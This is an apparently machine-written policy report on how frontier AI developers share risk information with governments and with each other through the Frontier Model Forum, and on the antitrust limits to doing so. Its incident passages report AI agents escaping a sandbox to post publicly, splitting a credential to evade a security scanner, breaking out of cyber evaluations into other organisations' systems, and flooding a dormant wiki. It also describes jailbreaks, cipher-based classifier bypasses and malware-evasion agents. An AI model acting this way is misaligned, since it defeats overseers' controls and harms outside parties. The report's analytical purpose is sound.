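# How AI companies and governments share information about frontier risks, and what industry coordination cannot do

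## What AI companies know that governments do not, and how it can reach them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Because the frontier keeps moving, laws define it using criteria a regulator can check, whether the computing power used to develop a model, the developer's revenue, or the model's capabilities. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, build these models. They test each model before release, monitor how customers use it afterwards, and use it for their own coding and research, sometimes long before outsiders can try it. They therefore tend to learn of new dangers first, and governments depend largely on the companies to tell them.

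CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the US government helped to fund and develop earlier emerging technologies, whereas private companies hold most of the critical information about frontier AI. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) compare AI with other dangerous industries. The US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data, and drug companies must submit trial protocols before testing starts. For AI systems that a company uses only in-house, California requires quarterly summaries of the risks but has no independent means of verifying them. Kwon and Casper include this law in their comparison, so they slightly overstate the case when they write that information about such systems moves outward "only when companies choose to disclose".

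### What a developer learns first

Companies get their earliest knowledge of frontier risks from tests on unreleased models. What a company tests for depends largely on its safety framework, a published document that sets out which dangers it looks for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's, the Preparedness Framework, concentrates on cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI that improves itself. Frameworks usually set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and if tests show that a model has reached one, the company must strengthen its safeguards before release.

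OpenAI applied this rule in September 2026. It announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Companies write these frameworks themselves, and at a summit in Seoul in 2024 the leading ones promised to manage their risks and be open with governments about how they do it. They have since begun to write a parallel set of documents in response to laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under the EU AI Act and uses legal thresholds of computing power, while the Preparedness Framework remains the company's own approach and may define catastrophic risk differently. A government can learn from a framework what the company is looking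 for, but it still needs the results.

Claude Mythos Preview shows how much those results can matter. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in a few weeks of testing, the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic gave the model to selected technology and security companies so they could repair their software first. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for such dangers, expected other developers to release comparable models within six to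 18 months. OpenAI's announcement about Astra came less than five months later.

A government can use that kind of lead time. Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin issued by California's cybersecurity centre on 28 April, urged the state's public bodies to secure privileged accounts at once and to shorten patching times for critical flaws within 30 to 90 days. The centre worked from published material: Anthropic's account of the model, security firms' analyses and a Reuters report. The bulletin came three weeks after the announcement, and a private warning could have started the work sooner.

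Companies also see the attacks on their safeguards. They usually train frontier models to refuse dangerous requests, and often add separate programs, called classifiers, that screen inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past these defences. Governments need to know how well the defences work before relying on them, and can help find weaknesses. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers. The testers found several ways past them, including requests disguised in ciphers and "universal" jailbreaks, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

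Other attackers want to steal the model itself. If they copied its weights, the numbers that training produces, they could run it without any of the developer's controls. Companies and governments both have useful information to share about this threat. Intelligence agencies know things about foreign hackers that no company does, and CSET wants them to share more of it. In a less serious breach, unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through an outside vendor's systems within weeks of its announcement, and Anthropic had to revoke their access.

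Misuse by customers is different because someone can do harm with an ordinary account whether the safeguards hold, fail or never come into play. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas, including fraud, surveillance, biological misuse and weapons development. In one case, an espionage group that Anthropic links to Russia targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected. The group also took more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority.

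The company could watch much of this happening and close the accounts. Warning foreign ministries, tracing the operators and prosecuting them are jobs for governments. Anthropic shares intelligence with authorities "where appropriate", which leaves much to its own judgement.

Misbehaviour by models inside the company is the least visible of all. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built to work alone for long periods, that was told to post its results only to the company's Slack channel. After about an hour it found a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and posted to a public GitHub page instead. In another case it split a login credential into fragments so that a security scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI's pre-release tests had not caught this kind of behaviour. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety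 Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed models reaching real organisations during tests.

Governments have a direct interest in what AI companies' models do, since the models may interact with government systems. OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that its models had interacted in unexpected ways with US government websites, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026). A product on sale produces user complaints, outside research and press coverage, but Kwon and Casper argue that a model used only inside a company produces none of these. Charnock and colleagues therefore want developers to disclose, among other things, how long their internal models run without human steering and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. These figures would let officials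 estimate how far an accident could spread before anyone noticed.

Companies sometimes don't know about a problem themselves, and a duty to report cannot reveal what their own monitoring has missed. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents. Most dated from May or June, and the company found or disclosed them only months later, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Of the four cases it added that week, all from June, OpenAI did not notice three until August or September.

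### Sharing, reporting and response

People often use "information sharing" to refer to three different activities. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that the leading US developers support, distinguishes them in its May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. Information sharing is the ongoing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge, which is usually voluntary and not triggered by a specific event. Incident reporting is formal notice to an authority that a defined event has happened. Incident response means containing an incident, repairing the damage and recovering. The table follows the Forum's comparison.

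| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuing | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Several ways at once | One way, typically from company to authority | Varies with the case |
| Purpose | Shared learning and prevention | Official awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
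| Actors | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | The company's own teams and the parties affected |

In April 2026, Anthropic briefed the Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that leads US cyber defence, on what its Mythos Preview model could do. Anthropic chose whom to brief, and a company official would not tell Axios whether that included the Pentagon. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said the reason for sharing was that "the government has to know about this stuff", according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026).

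In California, for example, the law requires a large developer that discovers a qualifying safety incident to notify the state within 15 days. The company cannot choose who receives the report or when it is due.

Responding to an incident is different from reporting it or sharing lessons from it. In 2026 several OpenAI models under cybersecurity evaluation exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, gained internet access and entered other organisations' systems. OpenAI investigated with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike. A single incident can call for response, reporting and sharing. Engineers stop the model, lawyers file a notice, and some weeks later the safety team warns its counterparts elsewhere about the weakness.

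Rules on reporting to governments can discourage companies from sharing information with each other. If telling a colleague at a rival firm about an odd result creates a duty to report it to a regulator, with possible penalties, the company's lawyers will advise the researcher to keep quiet. The Forum similarly argues that companies "will rationally limit what they share" if taking part exposes them to reporting requirements. Companies already have commercial reasons for silence. Details of internal use can reveal research strategy to competitors, an account of safeguards can help someone evade them, and news of an incident damages a company's reputation. Charnock and colleagues think companies could manage most of these risks by publishing summaries and giving the sensitive detail to regulators or trusted outsiders in confidence.

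The Forum also sees risks in reporting requirements. A broad definition of "incident" may produce so many trivial reports that serious ones are missed, and a deadline that requires full findings before an investigation is finished will produce unreliable reports. A duty to report does not provide the staff to act on the reports.

The Forum's members are the companies that would have to report, and its brief cites no case in which a company withheld information for fear of a reporting rule. The incentive it describes is still plausible, but it supports a fairly narrow conclusion, that sharing information with peers should not create a duty to report. If an event is serious enough to need a report, the company should have to report it whether or not it has told its peers.

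Near misses are harder cases, and the Forum would mostly leave them to voluntary channels. The GitHub episode at OpenAI did little evident damage but revealed a lot about what the model could do. Under a narrow definition of an incident, a government would have heard of it only because OpenAI decided to publish.

### Four routes to a government

Companies can share information through a consortium, which pools what they know and passes some of it on to governments. The Forum is the main example. Its members agreed in March 2025 to share information with one another about certain threats, flaws and dangerous capabilities, but as of May 2026 it was still exploring how to share with governments. CSET thinks it could be useful as a single point of contact between its members and national security agencies. Officials could then talk to one group instead of six companies, but they would hear only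 what those competitors were willing to pass on.

A company can also make a bilateral agreement with a government. The main government partners are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). These agreements can give officials the model to test, which is far more useful than a description of it. CISA's experience with Mythos Preview shows the difference. Two weeks after Anthropic announced the model and disclosed its briefings, CISA still had no access to it, although some other parts of the government were using it, according to two sources cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

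Politics can also make it harder for a government to act on what companies tell it. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) described how the White House's national cyber director was leading the response to the new models, but the administration was also in a public fight with Anthropic, and officials were wary of the subject.

Evidence of a dangerous AI capability can reach an office that is unable to act on it. To address this, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) called for a clearinghouse that would collect such evidence, through voluntary or compulsory reporting, and pass the noteworthy reports to whoever could defend against the danger. CSET has suggested that CAISI might do something similar, for instance by forwarding an evaluator's finding about a model's cyberattack skills to the Department of Homeland Security.

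Laws can require companies to disclose specific events and documents instead of leaving the choice to them. The European Union and California already impose such duties, and New York has passed a law, not yet in force, that requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours. Verification is the weak point. Kwon and Casper found that the two state laws give officials summaries of risk without the underlying test data, and provide no independent way to check the summaries.

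The remaining channel is people who speak up without the company's permission. In an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", current and former employees of frontier developers argued that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal activity, but that many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. California's statute now protects some employees who come forward, and CSET proposes adding a secure line to a government body for staff who see a company breaking its own published commitments.

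Outsiders can also discover incidents. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective revealed that OpenAI's agents had left about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. They had reconstructed the deleted pages from the site's edit history. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

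Those researchers could work only with what the agents had left in public view, but outsiders whom a company invites in can see more. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from a secure site on its premises. Protocols govern their work and when they may publish.

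## The Frontier Model Forum's agreement to share threats among its members

The assessors OpenAI admitted in November 2026 examine one company. Since March 2025, the leading US developers have also been able to warn one another about dangers to and from their models, under an agreement run by the Frontier Model Forum. Governments are not part of the agreement, but they benefit indirectly when a warning lets several companies fix a weakness that would otherwise have remained.

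Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. The companies planned in the founding announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, to share knowledge about risks with policymakers, academics, civil society and each other. The Forum's briefings and grants serve that wider audience, but the 2025 agreement covers only members.

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale. The company must also publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks, have a review process that can delay or suspend a release, and support the Forum financially for at least three years, according to the Forum's *Membership* page. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, is not a member, and neither is any Chinese developer.

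The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page describes a non-profit that is funded by its members' fees, does no lobbying and answers to a board of their representatives. Most of the board members listed in its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) run policy or public affairs at their companies. The Forum's operating revenue was $3 million in the 2025 financial year, up from $2 million the year before, which is very little for an organization with such rich members.

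### Three categories and nine uses

The Forum spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers on what the companies could share. It had already alerted researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on malicious use of its models. The agreement also covers information that companies have not published.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, from 28 March 2025, sets out three categories:

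- Vulnerabilities are flaws that could undermine a model's safety or security. A jailbreak is one example. Another is data poisoning, in which an attacker plants corrupted material in the data that a model learns from.
- Threats are attempts to get into a model or manipulate it without permission. A company might share the internet addresses that a hacking group uses, or its method of attack.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm. A company might warn the others that its new model can help someone make a biological weapon, or can act on its own in dangerous ways.

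A company probably reveals more commercially sensitive information when it reports a capability of concern than when it reports a threat. Rivals may learn from a warning about a new ability what an unreleased model can do and roughly how far along it is, but they learn nothing about the victim's research from an attacker's address.

The agreement therefore also restricts how the recipient may use the information. In its May 2026 issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, all of which must serve safety or security.

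| Permitted use | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve detection systems and build profiles of attackers |
| Safe development of models | Adjust safety training, for example by generating data that targets a known gap |
| Incident response | Prepare countermeasures against a specific threat in advance |
| Model evaluations | Design safety tests, including exercises in which testers attack a model |
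| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known methods of attack |
| Safety research | Advance research and help make independent evaluations possible |
| Safety guidance development | Inform internal policies and compliance procedures |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Get better at spotting misuse, intrusions and odd behaviour |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses in its own systems |

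Under these terms, a company could not use a rival's warning to win customers or copy a new ability. This rule must sometimes be hard to follow, since the people who fine-tune a model for safety may also work on making it more useful.

The nine permitted uses don't explicitly include passing a warning on to a government. A law could still compel a company that receives a warning to do that, but the list doesn't clearly allow the company to do it voluntarily. Officials will therefore probably depend on the company that found a flaw to tell them about it.

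### How a jailbreak could reach a rival's safeguards

The Forum has published enough to reconstruct part of what would happen if testers at one member company found a way of phrasing requests that got the company's model to answer questions about dangerous pathogens.

Discovery is the best-documented step: companies constantly look for jailbreaks, and some of their findings are public. A company that finds a jailbreak then has to decide whether to share it. The agreement is voluntary, and the Forum's public accounts of it include no severity threshold or deadline. Presumably the company's security team and a lawyer make the decision, perhaps after the company has fixed its own model.

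If they go ahead, the jailbreak clearly falls into the first category and enters the Forum's channel. The Forum describes the channel as secure and confidential, with a protocol for each kind of information. Members have shared whole "jailbreak repositories", so they evidently exchange collections of examples as well as single warnings. The Forum has not explained whether its staff check each item, whether recipients can see who sent it, or whether a sender can exclude a particular rival.

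The jailbreak is meant to reach the teams that build defences at the receiving company. The Forum says it keeps the agreement narrow partly to bring those teams together. An engineer there would probably try the same phrasing on the company's own model. If it worked, she could add it to the examples that train a classifier, or generate similar requests and train the model to refuse them. The agreement permits both, but it is again an inference that engineers do this with any given item, because the Forum has not published a case with a named flaw, a company that received it and a repair.

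Recipients may also tell the sender whether they are still exposed. A company that knew its rivals were vulnerable to a jailbreak might delay publishing it until they had fixed the problem, as security researchers commonly do with software flaws. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, called responsible disclosure "core to our mission" when he announced the agreement, but no published rule requires a recipient to report back or a sender to wait.

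### What the Forum has reported

The fullest account of results is the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a short update from 16 February 2026. It reports that members have shared vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that these have supported their safety work. The Forum has also used the channel to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, meaning requests in biology or cybersecurity that could come from a legitimate researcher or an attacker.

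The update gives no example of one member disclosing a capability of concern to another. Such disclosures may well have happened, because the update states that members shared information of the kinds the agreement covers. Information about these capabilities would matter most to a government, since it concerns what new models can do to everyone else, but the examples the Forum chose to mention are all about protecting models or handling risky requests.

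The Forum planned to extend the arrangement to other frontier developers as a pilot. In May 2026 it described the first year's results as "promising" and credited the sharing with concrete improvements at member companies, but gave no figures.

Outsiders can confirm that the agreement exists, who signed it and roughly what it covers, but fairly little else. Meserole described it to a House subcommittee in June 2026 and confirmed that all six members are parties to it (Meserole (2026), *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The announcement, the annual report, the February update and the May brief do not give the agreement's text or the number of items shared, and they describe no penalty for a company that misuses a rival's information or keeps a serious flaw to itself. The membership conditions require companies to take part in the Forum's workshops and activities but set no minimum for sharing.

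Some of this secrecy is sensible, since publishing working jailbreaks would help attackers. But the Forum could publish the number of items in each category, the usual delay between discovery and warning, and the percentage of items that led to a fix, and attackers would learn almost nothing. Without such numbers, an official can't tell whether members exchange information actively or share only a few uncontroversial items a year.

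### The distillation case

The best public evidence that members use the channel for something urgent concerns adversarial distillation. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and developers routinely do it with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. It is adversarial when done at scale on another company's model, against that company's terms, to copy the model's abilities.

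In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distillation attacks on its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek is the best known of the three, but it accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges by Anthropic's count.

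The developers wanted different things from Claude. DeepSeek's accounts asked it to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer step by step, which produces training material for a reasoning model. They also had Claude grade answers against criteria and rewrite politically sensitive questions in forms that would pass Chinese censorship. Moonshot targeted coding, data analysis and computer use, while MiniMax targeted coding and the use of software tools. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release.

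These campaigns are hard for one company to see in full. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers that spread requests over large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. A single request could look harmless, and the pattern appeared only when similar requests arrived tens of thousands of times from accounts that shared payment methods or timing.

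A second company's records can help with attribution. Anthropic based its attributions on internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from industry partners that had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It also shared technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. The accusations rest mainly on Anthropic's own account, and most of the evidence outsiders would need to test them is private. But other US developers had made similar complaints. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were harvesting its models' outputs.

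Anthropic's post did not mention the Forum. On 6 April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were using the Forum to share information and detect such attempts. This fits the agreement's second category reasonably well, since fraudulent accounts are a form of unauthorised access.

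Bloomberg called the collaboration rare, but rivals found this kind of sharing more attractive than most, partly because the culprits were outside the group. A company that passes on a list of suspicious accounts does not reveal a weakness in its safeguards or a plan for its next model, and it can expect useful lists in return because the same resellers attack several companies. Sharing also protected each member's revenue and its lead over competitors. Officials were unlikely to object because the US government was already restricting exports of advanced chips to slow Chinese AI development.

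Distillation also raises a safety concern. Meserole told Congress that it can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards, so anyone can misuse the copy if its developer releases it openly. Anthropic makes the same argument. I find no reason in the public record to doubt that the companies believe this.

But commercial and safety motives aligned in this case, so it provides little evidence of what a member would do when a warning would hurt its commercial interests, such as one about a flaw in its own unreleased model.

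### What competitors may tell each other

Even in this favourable case, the companies were unsure how much they could lawfully share, according to Bloomberg. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) highlighted this uncertainty, citing Bloomberg's report, in comments to the US antitrust agencies in 2026.

The main US antitrust statute, the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement almost automatically, such as price-fixing between competitors. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which means examining the market, the agreement's effects on competition and its business justification. This analysis is slow and expensive, and its outcome can be hard to predict.

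Exchanging information is not illegal in itself, but the legal risk grows when competitors exchange private, commercially sensitive facts that could help them coordinate. ICLE gives the example of RealPage, whose software recommends rents. The Justice Department objected when the software used competing landlords' private data, including actual lease prices and discounts, but its proposed settlement let the software use public information and a landlord's own records.

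That reasoning suggests that Forum members should be fairly safe sharing a jailbreak or a hacker's internet address, because neither helps companies coordinate prices or output. Sharing prices, customer terms or release dates would be much riskier. Capabilities of concern fall somewhere in between, because a rival can also learn from a warning about a dangerous ability what is coming and when. The agreement reduces this risk by limiting recipients to the nine permitted uses. The Forum says that its legal arrangements ensure compliance with antitrust law, but it cites no published court ruling or agency opinion on the agreement.

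Companies had official guidance on such questions until December 2024, when the agencies withdrew guidelines issued in 2000 without replacing them. Under those guidelines, the agencies would ordinarily not challenge most collaborations whose participants held no more than 20% of the affected market. The agencies asked for comments on new guidelines in February 2026, as Bloomberg's *US Regulators Plan Guide for When Business Rivals Can Share Data* (2026) reported, and were still working on them in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

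Restoring the old threshold would probably not help the Forum, whose members together are likely to hold far more than 20% of the market for frontier models. ICLE therefore also wants a safe harbour for sharing intelligence about cyber threats. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a think tank, asked for one that also covers AI safety. State attorneys general, who can bring their own antitrust cases, oppose fixed safe harbours for information sharing and prefer to assess each arrangement as a whole, according to *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*.

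It is hard to know how much sharing the antitrust uncertainty prevents. ICLE argues that the harm lies mainly in collaborations that never happen. Its example is a 2025 joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic, which covered only publicly released models. Antitrust concerns may have kept unreleased models out, but as competitors, the two companies had reason to keep those private anyway.

One US law already gives some protection to companies that share information about cyber threats. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that the Act authorises companies to share this information with the government and each other. Companies that follow its rules are protected from lawsuits and antitrust claims. The Act also limits public disclosure of what they share and regulators' use of it, according to Mondaq's *Cybersecurity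 Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses*. For cyber threats, the limit on regulators' use addresses the Forum's concern that sharing could expose a company to its regulators.

The Act is in force in early December 2026, but only until 11 December unless Congress renews it. It first lapsed from 30 September to 12 November 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) describes a second lapse of several days after 30 January 2026. A renewal in February extended the Act to the end of September, and DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) reported the extension to December.

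Industry groups want Congress to extend the protections through 2035 as part of the annual defence bill. The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, chair of the homeland security committee, who insists that a long renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Denis Calderone, a security executive quoted in Alger's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (2026), said some organisations stopped sharing entirely during the 2025 lapse until they knew the protections were back.

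Even if the Act were made permanent, it would cover only part of what the Forum's members agreed to share. The Act protects the sharing of cyber threat indicators and defensive measures, so a hacking group's internet addresses should qualify, but a finding that a model can help make a biological weapon is a different kind of information. It is less clear whether the Act covers information about distillation, because the copying may consist of ordinary-looking requests from customers who lied about their identity.

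Meserole's requests to Congress match these gaps. He asked for clear guidance on which security information companies can share under existing antitrust and export control law, and said it would be especially valuable for distillation. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, and sharing a detailed technical warning might involve such a transfer. He also asked when information that a company volunteers to an agency could become public. He did not ask for an exemption from antitrust law, and the Forum has a policy against lobbying.

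Some senators would go further and give AI companies a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing threat information. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, describes a July 2026 bill from Senators Banks and Schiff that would do this. In September, Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported an effort to add an exemption to the defence bill.

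### Why an agreement to slow down is different

By then the argument had moved from sharing warnings to coordinating a slowdown. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Four days later, Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, as saying that the company had been in talks with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together.

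A company can slow down alone without raising an antitrust problem. Anthropic did something similar in April when it withheld Mythos Preview from the public. If five rivals also promise to hold back, each gives up a chance to overtake the others, and customers lose the better or cheaper products that competition might have brought. An antitrust lawyer would recognise this as a restriction on output, though it limits the pace of improvement rather than the number of goods.

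Subscribers to the companies' chatbots have already made that argument in court. *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed in California on 18 September, accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of agreeing to limit how fast their models improve. The case is at an early stage and the accusation is unproven. Hetzscholdt (2026) considers the claim of harm to consumers the weakest part of the lawsuit because the alleged pact is so recent. That post, *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust*, credits ChatGPT as its writer.

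The lawsuit also shows how lawful sharing could be used as evidence of an unlawful agreement. Companies do not break the law merely by slowing down at the same time, since each may have decided separately. A plaintiff needs further facts that make an agreement plausible, and these can include meetings between the companies. Suppose one Forum member warned the others about a dangerous ability and all six then delayed their next models. Each might have decided alone, on good evidence, but they would have to explain the coincidence. Careful records of who decided what, and a rule against discussing release plans in the Forum, would help them do so.

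Good motives do not exempt an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In a 1978 case, the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected the defence, because antitrust law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is too dangerous. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought the decision might prevent agencies from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition at all.

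The companies have more freedom to agree on a safety standard than on a limit to how fast they develop AI. Competitors often design industry standards together, and a shared test for dangerous abilities might still let each company pass it as quickly as it could. But a demanding standard could slow everyone down as much as a speed limit would, and could keep out smaller rivals that can't afford to comply. The planned standards body for frontier AI will have to deal with both problems.

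Most of the Chamber's experts opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would be useful. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it expects to challenge a plan they have described. In 2020, the department issued one concluding that a platform for licensing 5G wireless patents was unlikely to harm competition. Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests.

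People who agree on little else were suspicious of the companies' request. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted that companies wanting both more regulation and an antitrust exemption were sincere, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect the leading companies from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it a ruse.

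Even if these critics are wrong about the companies' motives, they could be right to resist the exemption. A broad exemption would let the firms with the most to gain from weaker competition decide how much competition is safe. Limiting it to threat information would greatly reduce that risk and still address the problem Meserole described. If frontier development needs to slow down, a government can require it by law, and each company can comply without making an agreement with its rivals.

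## What the Forum passes to policymakers and academics

The antitrust problem largely disappears when the Frontier Model Forum publishes what it knows. The Forum's founding mandate, which it quoted in February 2026, also called for secure ways to share information with governments. So far, governments and academics have received its published documents, and a few researchers have received grants.

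### What the Forum publishes

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs, five technical reports, one research update, five public comments and one testimony to Congress, dating from October 2023 to the end of July 2026. Most of the briefs and reports explain how developers test for dangerous abilities and guard against them, in biology, cybersecurity and, more recently, AI agents.

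All five listed comments went to US bodies, and none to the European Union or Britain. Four were for NIST, the US standards agency, or its AI testing institute, and covered subjects such as misuse of models and the security of agents. The fifth concerned the federal AI Action Plan.

The Forum also presented its views on information sharing at a NIST workshop in May 2026. According to one of its slides, the Forum is not involved in mandatory incident reporting, so officials who want to know about a particular accident have to ask the company involved.

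A March 2025 brief comes closest to a general rule on who should receive which information. According to the Frontier Model Forum's summary, it sorts information from biological safety tests into three tiers: what can be public, what should go only to trusted expert networks, and what companies should keep private. The summary does not specify whether those networks would include government officials.

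### What one report adds

The Frontier Model Forum's technical report on cyber risks, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), is a good test of how useful these documents are to policymakers. It puts the cyber thresholds from members' already published safety frameworks side by side and adds what their experts said in discussion. The table paraphrases the thresholds as of January 2026. Microsoft and OpenAI use several levels, so the table includes only their highest.

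| Company | What a model would have to do |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to add harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | Break into a well-protected corporate network automatically, exploit critical unknown flaws before defenders can fix them, or cause widespread economic damage through scams |
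| Microsoft ("Critical") | Help a low-skilled person exploit major flaws, or help an expert group use novel methods against hardened targets |
| OpenAI ("Critical") | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or attack hardened targets in new ways when given only a goal |

Microsoft and OpenAI define "Critical" quite differently. A model that helped a novice exploit major flaws would be "Critical" at Microsoft, but would not meet OpenAI's definition on that basis alone. An official who hears that a model has reached a critical level needs to know whose scale the company is using.

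The Forum did find that most frameworks cover two broad dangers: models that significantly help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and models that can carry out a whole attack on their own.

The gaps the Forum admits are probably more useful for a government to know about. The companies have not agreed on what counts as "significant" help, so each uses its own judgement. Their frameworks also focus on help to novices and generally set no threshold for help to skilled, well-resourced hacking groups. The Forum acknowledges that these groups may be able to do the most harm, and national security officials are likely to worry about them most.

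Test results are hard to compare too. The Forum lists nine public benchmarks that members have cited, though it says the list is incomplete. None of the nine has been cited by all six companies, and only two have been cited by more than one. One of those two, SWE-bench Verified, tests ordinary software engineering. Even when two companies use the same hacking exercise, they may give their models different tools and instructions. The most realistic tests use simulated networks, but often no one is defending them.

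A policymaker could not have learned all this from one company's framework, and a company would have had little reason to point out that its results are hard to compare with its rivals'. But the report does not indicate which models were close to a threshold. It appeared on 13 February 2026, less than two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

### Why policymakers were surprised

On 4 June 2026, Meserole told a House subcommittee that the new models' cyber capabilities were in line with the trend and should not have surprised anyone. In early 2025, researchers had forecast that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. At the start of 2026, the leading models scored around 80%, and Mythos Preview later scored 93%.

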